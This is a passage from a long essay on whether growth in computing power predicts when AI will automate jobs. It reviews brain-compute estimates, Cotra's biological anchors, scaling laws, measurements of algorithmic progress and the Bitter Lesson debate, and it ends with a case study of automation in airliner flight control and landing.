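| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | 2023 | Before 2020 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 2033 | Before 2020 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 2040 | 2020 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2053 | 2033 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10²² | 2080 | 2060 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2100 | 2080 |

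The estimates in the $1,000 column span nearly 80 years. Grace expressed the same uncertainty as a price and found that renting a brain's worth of hardware in 2015 cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. A forecast about jobs can leave out the last two rows, since an autopilot does not need to reproduce a pilot's cell chemistry. That still leaves a gap of 30 years between Moravec's estimate and the one for the least demanding simulation.

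### Speed without a program

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought AI was held back more by ignorance of how to program computers than by their speed. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) he held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those machines ran at about 1 MIPS, so he and Moravec disagreed about the compute needed by a factor of 100 million. McCarthy took heavy computation as a sign that a program's designers didn't understand the task. If a program needs a great deal of computation to play chess as well as a person, for example, its designers don't understand how to play efficiently. He reported that most AI researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come.

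Moravec answered with the history of the field. By his account, computers became 100,000 times as powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper machines as prices fell. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. The timing supports him, but researchers also changed their methods in those years. Moravec describes how early text readers used hand-built feature detectors, while those on machines above 100 MIPS learned typefaces from examples. Faster computers made that learning practical, so this history doesn't show how much of the progress came from speed and how much from new ideas.

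Hanson asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, then a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it is the fastest machine that any AI researcher can use, then Moravec needed to show that this machine had also not become faster for 30 years. Moravec replied that AI groups could rarely afford supercomputers, and that the unusual parallel machines some of them received were hard to use. In 1992 he tried to run his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, as much as two ordinary workstations.

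Moravec then built a small model to answer Hanson. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the cost of computing halves every year, and they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget get there in year 14, provided that ten people can make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec doubted this, because discovery takes many attempts and some luck. Hanson pointed out that the forecast then depends on how many attempts AI requires and how quickly people and machines can make them. Moravec had no figure for either. He still believed that compute determined the pace of progress "under current circumstances", but he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

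Another commentator, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, called speed "just one necessary condition". He recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second and had produced little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, whereas AI programs had been running on a hundred-millionth of the power he thought they needed. This is a good argument that too little compute prevents intelligence, which Duch had not denied, but it gives no reason to think that enough compute produces intelligence.

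### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the 2020 chip in Carlsmith's report already matched his 10¹⁴ instructions per second, at ten times his price. With compute per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, $1,000 buys that much in 2027 or 2028, or in 2023 or 2024 using Grace's conversion between instructions and FLOPs. Both estimates fall in the 2020s, as he forecast. Kurzweil did worse, because 10¹⁶ operations per second cost about $1 million in 2020, a thousand times what he had expected. Both comparisons make the forecasts look somewhat better than they were, since they use the peak speed of a graphics chip on work that suits it. Moravec made this distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

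In Scientific American, Moravec predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with 20,000 MIPS, the computing power he attributed to a lizard, would do almost any simple chore. No such robot was on sale in 2010, even though a few high-end desktop computers already had 50,000 MIPS when he wrote.

He had also said that if his assumption was wrong, people would one day find human or animal skills that robots still lacked even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. Ordinary housework looked like such a skill in 2020, when a chip capable of the 10¹⁴ operations per second he had estimated for the brain cost $10,000. A defender can reply that the brain needs 10¹⁷, which is within Carlsmith's range. Because the estimate is so uncertain, his assumption is hard to refute, at least until cheap hardware passes the top of the range.

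The software that did improve dramatically was software that learns, and training it takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP on each picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A single chip running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would have needed more than 30 years for that. Moravec foresaw this in 1998, when he imagined factory computers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's that would train programs and copy them into every robot. But his date was for the robot's own computer, and he didn't calculate when anyone could afford the training.

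Training also changes the dispute with McCarthy. Carlsmith says it turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". In 2007 McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and thought they would improve once researchers understood how people divide the board into smaller problems. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing about five million games against itself. McCarthy may still be right that understanding is missing, since a much more efficient program could exist that nobody knows how to write. But he didn't allow for how far compute could substitute for that understanding.

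### Cotra's biological anchors

If compute can produce the program as well as run it, a forecaster can try to estimate how much each takes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, drew on his estimates of the compute needed to run a brain-sized system to estimate how much it would take to train one. There is no single way to derive a training figure from the brain, so she used several comparisons, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI counts six of them. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up, and the evolution anchor is all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons.

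Other anchors depend on how long a system must work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. If that takes a second, each training example needs little compute, but if it takes a year, each example requires running the system for a year. Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted range and compared it with what the largest project could afford each year, given its budget, the price of compute and the efficiency of training methods. Her central date for AI that could transform the economy was in the early 2050s.

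If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Carlsmith estimates, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 18 years. That is about twice what GPT-3's training took. Training compute was growing fivefold a year, so the largest models passed the brain's total by about 2022, but none of them could do everything an 18-year-old can. Either Carlsmith's figure is too low, or the training methods of the time used compute much less efficiently than a child's brain does.

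Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces the main error to training methods. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's revised version of the model with data from Epoch AI. The forecasts had *effective compute*, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods, growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of compute, but she assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency tripled each year. She had acknowledged doing little research on this input, for which her main source was a single study of image-recognition programs.

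The gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in her model was about a trillionfold. It would take 22 years to close at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Faster growth has a similar effect in the full models, which are more complicated. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Several critics saw weaknesses early. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such method had appeared by 2026, and that dropping every anchor except a human brain working on tasks of hours to days barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that the evidence on training methods was thin.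 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra used fixed values where she should have used ranges, which made the results look more certain than they were. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

The retrospective's evidence doesn't fully support its favorable view of the method. The corrected date of 2030 is another forecast, which Astral Codex Ten supports by saying that it agrees with what people in the field currently expect. Many of them have been watching the same growth in compute, so their agreement isn't independent. The data from 2020 to 2025 show how fast effective compute grew, but they can't yet test Cotra's estimate of how much is enough.

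Compute-based models have since spread into economics. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which names Moravec and Cotra as inspirations, links the compute available for training and running AI to the share of work tasks that machines can do, and then to economic output. Users can set how much compute full automation requires. The model leaves out the supply and quality of training data and the possibility that manual tasks are harder to automate than mental ones. A surgeon's stitching and a scientist's data analysis therefore differ in the model only in how much compute is needed to automate them.

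## What more compute buys, and what better methods buy

In the few fields where researchers have measured how performance changes with compute, performance grew far more slowly than compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of how much compute programs used and how well they performed in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, which means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance.

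| Field | Measure | Change with ten times the compute | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | Average error | −0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration, BP | Wells that find oil | +43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

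The chess line is Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(*C*), where *C* is the number of positions a program examines per second and Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess. Each tenfold increase in *C* adds 242 points, and a player with that advantage can expect to score about 80% against an opponent. For Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second, the formula gives 3,087, about 200 points above the highest rating any human has held. That is too high for a machine that won its match against Kasparov by only one game point, but programs' ratings typically differ from the line by about 180 points.

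Chess also shows where the logarithm comes from. If each player has ten moves to choose from, a program that looks four turns ahead has to examine 10,000 positions, and one that looks six turns ahead, a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in each of the three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

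Exponential growth in hardware produces linear gains in performance, and often slow ones. If price-performance doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times the compute after 6.6 years. In that time a chess program would gain about 240 rating points. Three-day temperature forecasts in the United States were off by an average of 3.0 °F in 2017, and cutting that error to 2.0 °F would take a thousand times the compute, or about 20 years of hardware progress.

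Some of these lines are much better supported than others. Thompson and his colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract compute figures for only five programs. They planned to study four oil companies but kept only one, because two had too few data points and they didn't trust the third's drilling records. The BP line can't continue for long, since three tenfold increases in compute would add more than 100 percentage points.

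The last column of the table doesn't separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programming. In chess, compute explains 88% of the variation, but programs improved over the same decades in which computers got faster, so the 88% includes improvements that came from both, and better programming could account for more than the remaining 12%. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop processor. Their better evidence that compute matters comes from engineers' experiments. The US weather agency, for example, can take a forecast that has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and check whether the result improves before it pays for a faster machine.

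Chess was a good subject for a forecast because Elo ratings could measure both the gain from faster hardware and the strength a machine needed to match the champion. When Deep Blue's designers planned their hardware, they estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, and they knew the champion's rating. Surgery and research have no comparable rating for a forecaster to use as a target.

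### Scaling laws

Language models are the programs for which researchers have studied the effect of compute most closely. During training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as a power of training compute over several orders of magnitude. Relations of this kind are known as *neural scaling laws*, and a common form is

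*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that remains because text is never fully predictable, and *A* and α are constants fitted to the data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models and used *E* = 1.9 and α = 0.093.

Suppose a model on this curve has a loss of 2.9, or 1.0 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, which lowers the loss to 2.71. A hundred times the compute lowers it to 2.55, and a thousand times to 2.43. Each tenfold increase therefore helps less than the one before, with improvements of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.13. With a thousand times the compute, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from 5.5% to 8.8%, compared with 15% for a perfect model. Halving the distance to the floor takes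 about 1,700 times the compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found an exponent of 0.154, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With that exponent, halving the distance takes 90 times the compute.

Nobody can tell from a loss of 2.43 whether a model could plan an operation. Loss is an average over every token, so in a medical note the token that gives the dose counts no more than the comma after it. A model can also predict text better than another and still do worse on a test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han report that, at their largest compute budget, a later model design called NeoX scored below the older GPT-2 design on a set of ten question-answering tests, despite its lower loss on a separate body of text. They suspect noise in the tests, which would itself make it harder to infer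 ability from loss.

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) come somewhat closer to a job, but each covers only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them along an S-shaped curve. Equal steps in capability can take a score from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, then to 88%, so steady progress looks like a sudden breakthrough on a single benchmark.

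On their scale, capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, as it does in the five older fields. OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 is at 1.60 and its GPT-5 of 2025 at 2.65. With the same methods and data, ten times the compute adds about 0.39, so reaching GPT-5's level from GPT-4's through compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much. That figure is rough, because the 0.39 comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimate ranges from about 200 to about 6,000 times depending on the family. Ho and his colleagues also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism, so even a reliable figure would be little guide to how well a model handles an emergency in a cockpit.

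### How to measure better methods

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a program reach the same result with less compute. Researchers measure it by fixing a score and comparing how much compute programs from different years needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of neural-network research. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each one reached that accuracy, and counted the operations the training took.

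By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law at its original rate would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years. The 44-fold figure counts all 90 of AlexNet's passes through the data. AlexNet was already close to its final accuracy after 62, and if Hernandez and Brown had counted only those, the gain would have been 30-fold.

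For language models, an earlier study that Ho led in 2024 estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. In the 2025 study, he and his colleagues first estimated how much capability each family of Llama models gained from compute alone. They then subtracted that from the progress of the leading models and attributed the rest to better methods and data. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall a year, but the three families gave rates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

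Other recent estimates are even further apart. One of the highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and gets 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. At the low end, Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold a year in experiments with small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's group, gives about 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews this literature and guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold. He adds that he might give a different answer on another day.

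| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy on images | 1.7-fold |
| Ho's 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | about 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on text, extrapolated from small models | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy tests, small models | 1.57-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
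| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | recent years | Capability in general, a best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Part of the spread is noise, because trend lines fitted to only a handful of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and matched it with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement per year. Another part comes from the assumption in Ho's 2024 study that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the rate could be as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

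The higher estimates may also count compute as saved when someone else has used it. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the compute. This is a thirtyfold gain only if the compute used to train the large model is left out.

Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also from Gundlach's group, looked at the cost of running models instead of training them. It found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that about threefold comes from better methods once the effects of competition and cheaper hardware are removed. That matches Ho's 2024 figure for training and is close to a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026)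 objects that the three figures describe different things, so they don't confirm one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for training. The date a forecaster arrives at therefore depends partly on which of these estimates they treat as settled.

### Where the efficiency came from

If methods improve threefold a year through a steady stream of inventions, a forecaster can treat that progress as a second Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues tested this premise by starting from a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and swapping its components for older versions one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute each. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements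 partly overlap, and both figures are far below 22,000.

Experiments with different amounts of compute accounted for most of the missing progress. Before the Transformer, the standard design was the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widens with more compute because LSTMs improve more slowly. Extrapolating to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to Transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, with the first two improvements contributing 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

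Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline and the size of the training run. If nobody invented anything new, efficiency measured against an LSTM would still improve by 63% a year because training runs grow, while efficiency measured against an ordinary Transformer would not improve. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small training run, would have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency from a decade of new methods, less than Moore's law delivered in hardware.

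The study's weak point is that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to models that used 10²². Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs carefully, so a better recipe might narrow the difference. The study also relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better training data instead of testing it.

Patel and Han tested this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public model design and a representative public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching designs cut it 3.7-fold. The early text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later text was drawn from a far larger collection of web pages, with a program selecting those most likely to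 improve a model. Together, the two changes cut compute about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold expected if the separate savings multiplied.

Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and they both doubt that the ratio holds for leading models. Carefully chosen text helps a small network a lot because its capacity is limited, while a large one can absorb almost anything. They also point out that many design changes keep large training runs from breaking down rather than saving compute. Without those changes, developers couldn't have used the larger compute budgets.

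### Hardware's share of the growth

Genewein and colleagues combine hardware, spending and methods into a single rate. Compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of methods threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold, or one order of magnitude.

Because the factors multiply, we compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 are 0.41, 0.92 and 1.10, which add up to 2.42. Better hardware contributes 0.41 of that, or about one sixth. The factor for methods is very uncertain, so the next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of it, keeping hardware and spending the same.

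| Yearly gain from methods | Hardware | Spending | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| 3-fold (Genewein and colleagues) | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 11% | 25% | 64% |

Hardware's share of recent progress stays between a tenth and a quarter across the whole range. Brain and Moravec extended only the price-performance curve, so they left out most of what has driven that progress. That omission alone should have made their dates too late. But spending can't keep growing at this rate for decades, and without that growth the yearly factor drops from 11.25 to 4.5.

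The contributions in the table partly overlap. If Gundlach and his colleagues are right, much of the gain from methods appeared only because developers trained on more compute, so some of the gain listed under methods is due equally to hardware and spending. Better hardware may also have attracted some of the investment.

A bigger difficulty is that effective compute is still an input. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to it or only with its logarithm. A tenfold yearly increase in effective compute would mean explosive progress if growth is proportional, but steady progress if it is logarithmic. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, the leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, which favours logarithmic growth. But the zero and the unit of that scale are conventions, and equal steps on it needn't be equally useful. The last small step that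 lets a machine do a whole job unaided might be worth more than all the earlier ones.

Greater efficiency also makes existing abilities cheaper without adding new ones. If running costs fall fourfold a year, a rate Genewein and his colleagues consider conservative, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds an economic model around this distinction. In his model, cheaper computation helps only with tasks a machine can already do, and the remaining tasks limit total output. The same limit applies to surgery, where a thousand copies of a program that can't stop a bleed could not replace a surgeon. Older models assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer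 science students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on the first GPT models.

### Sutton's lesson and the replies

The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton wrote that over 70 years of AI, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. General methods that could use more computation, above all search and learning, overtook them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, falling hardware costs determine which methods win, and a forecaster doesn't need to predict the ideas.

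Sutton's claim is stronger when it includes the discovery of methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The LSTM results suggest why. The Transformer looks like a modest improvement on a small computer and a major one only at scale. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. If finding good methods requires running big experiments, cheaper compute also speeds up their discovery.

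The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and collected and labelled the training images. He also doubted that Moore's law would continue long enough for researchers to rely on waiting for more compute. The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a similar point about Go in 2018. DeepMind's programs learned by playing against themselves, but their designers had built in the rules and a method for searching through moves. Marcus thinks AI in general needs more built-in structure like this.

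Yann LeCun, who developed the image networks Brooks was discussing, thinks that training on text leaves out something basic, a model of how the physical world behaves. In a 2022 paper he argued that people can learn to drive in about 20 hours as teenagers because they already have such a model, and he proposed a different kind of network that would learn one from observation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, has moved partly toward this view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

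Other sceptics think data is the scarce input. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress compute doesn't explain, since most of it comes from better data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and suspects that developers have mainly widened the range of examples. If so, each new job requires its own supply of examples.

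Experiments that change one input at a time are the best way to choose between these views, and they partly support each side. Sutton's side can point out that changes to the Transformer after 2017 helped little in Gundlach's experiments, so an early version with a large budget would do nearly as well as a later one. But no affordable budget would have made up for the LSTM's flatter curve, so overcoming that limit took a new idea. Patel and Han's results support the case for data, at least for small models. Ho also observed that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than old inventions becoming more useful at larger scale.

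None of this settles LeCun's objection, because a model that has seen a million examples of a task can score well on it even if it could not have learned the task from ten. To test the objection, researchers could measure how many examples successive models need to master a task absent from their training data. If that number fell as compute grew, with no change of method, the case that an idea is missing would weaken considerably.

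How much a shortage of data would slow AI also depends on the job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that this would slow progress without stopping it. AlphaGo Zero needed no recorded games because a computer can apply the rules of Go and count the score. Programming and mathematics partly share that advantage because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, so more compute produces more training data. Recordings of surgery are scarce, and faster computers don't increase the number of operations available to record.

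## Flying an airliner

Brain expected airlines to dismiss their pilots in 2015 because, as he correctly noted, autopilots already did much of the flying. Machines could control an airliner long before computers were fast, so a shortage of compute explains less about why the forecast was wrong here than in surgery or research. But a pilot also navigates, watches for traffic and weather, talks to air traffic controllers, deals with failures, and decides what to do when the flight can't go as planned.

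| Part of the job | What machines do on airliners now | What pilots still do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Hold height, speed and heading for most of the flight, and land on suitably equipped runways | Taxi, take off and make most landings |
| Navigation | Work out the position and follow a stored route | Enter, check and change the route |
| Seeing and avoiding | Detect other aircraft by their radio transponders, and on some types steer clear of them | Look out for anything without a transponder, and judge storms on the weather radar |
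| Talking to controllers | Carry routine instructions as text on some routes | Speak and listen on the radio |
| Managing failures | Switch to backup equipment and display a checklist | Carry out the checklist, and work out what has failed when the warnings are unclear |
| Deciding when plans break down | Supply data on fuel, weather and landing distance | Choose whether to divert, and where |

### Automatic landing in 1965

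On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident flying from Paris to London made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. Moore had published his projection about chips less than two months earlier. The Trident's landing system used analogue circuits, in which a voltage stands for a quantity such as height, rather than a digital computer.

So little calculation was enough because equipment on the ground replaced the pilot's view of the runway. Landing systems of this kind work as follows:

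1. Two radio transmitters beside the runway mark the approach path, one for left and right and one for up and down. A receiver on the aircraft turns each signal into a number that gives the distance from the path.
2. The autopilot steers to keep both numbers near zero until the aircraft is about 50 feet above the runway.
3. A radio altimeter measures the remaining height, and the autopilot raises the nose so that the aircraft sinks more slowly. Pilots call this the flare.

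A textbook rule for the flare sets the rate of descent to *h*/τ + *c*, where *h* is the height and τ and *c* are constants. If τ is 5 seconds and *c* is 2 feet per second, an aircraft at 50 feet sinks at 12 feet per second, about the normal rate on an approach. At 10 feet it sinks at 4 feet per second, and it touches down at 2. Each update takes one division and one addition. Real systems add corrections for wind and other factors, but the formulas stay short.

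Automatic landing works only at airports that have the transmitters that guide the aircraft, and it can't detect a truck on the runway. Controllers also have to leave larger gaps between aircraft so that nothing disturbs the signals. That is one reason pilots still make most landings by hand.

### Slow processors in many copies

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Concorde already had an analogue system that controlled all of those surfaces electrically. The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, was the first airliner to do this with digital computers. Two of its five main flight-control computers use the Motorola 68010 processor and the other three use the Intel 80186, according to three engineers at the A320's French manufacturer (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls,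 From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*).

Chips of that kind ran at about 1 MIPS. Each of the five computers has two channels with at least one processor apiece, so together they ran at about 10 MIPS, a ten-millionth of what Moravec thought a brain needed. The aircraft can fly safely on just one of them.

Later Airbuses got faster chips, though they were not fast by desktop standards. *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, lists the chips.

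| Aircraft | In service from | Processor in the primary computers | Processor in the secondary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 | 1988 | Motorola 68010 | Intel 80186 |
| A330 and A340 | 1993 | Intel 80386 | Intel 80286 |
| A340-500 and -600 | 2002 | Intel 486, 32 MHz | SHARC, 40 MHz |
| A380 | 2007 | PowerPC 755, 66–98 MHz | SHARC, 40 MHz |

The Pentium 4 in a home computer of 2000 had a clock at least 15 times as fast as the one in the A380's primary computers.

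Engineers used extra hardware for safety instead of speed. In every A320 flight-control computer, one channel gives the commands and a second calculates them independently. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Two companies' teams built the two types of computer with different processors, so that one design mistake couldn't disable all five computers. They wrote four separate software packages where one would have been enough, according to Briere and colleagues.

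Boeing's 777 has even more copies. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers, each with three "lanes" that all calculate the same commands. The computers compare their results and use the middle value, so a single wrong answer has no effect. An airline may carry passengers for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of order, provided they are in different computers. The three lanes of each computer use different processors, which a 1996 conference paper by Boeing's engineers identifies as an AMD 29050, a Motorola 68040 and an Intel 80486. All three were ordinary chips of around 1990.

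Aviation Today's *Boeing integrated avionics takes another step forward* (2003) describes the separate hardware that runs the 777's displays and flight management. Pairs of AMD 29050 chips work in step, and the system compares all their inputs and outputs. As soon as they differ, it stops sending results until tests show that the processors are sound.

Aircraft had enough compute for control and navigation at least 15 years before Brain wrote. This part of his forecast didn't depend on faster computers, and he could reasonably treat it as nearly settled.

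### Cameras and radio calls

An aircraft that lands without radio beams has to find the runway with a camera, which does take modern computing power. Moravec estimated that doing the work of one retina takes 1,000 MIPS, a thousand times the speed of an A320 processor. Carlsmith's example of an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture. At 30 pictures a second, it would need 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, five times what the world's fastest supercomputer managed in 1993. For this task, hardware improved as the forecasters had predicted, and by 2020 a single $10,000 chip could run the network at that rate with less than 1% of its capacity.

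Airbus tested computer vision on a large airliner between 2018 and 2020. In December 2019 an A350-1000 took off automatically at Toulouse, using camera images to recognise the runway, and it later taxied and landed the same way. A photograph in FLYER shows the two pilots' hands hovering over the controls. Airbus counted more than 500 flights in the project, but about 450 of them only gathered video for developing the software. Six flights tested the automatic system, with five take-offs and landings each. These tests are good evidence that the system can take off and land, but thirty landings are too few to show much about its reliability.

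Taxiing needed its own project because an airport has no radio beam along every taxiway and is full of vehicles, signs and other aircraft. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports that in October 2026 Airbus finished three years of work on using AI to help crews move aircraft between gate and runway, after 500 hours of testing on the tarmac.

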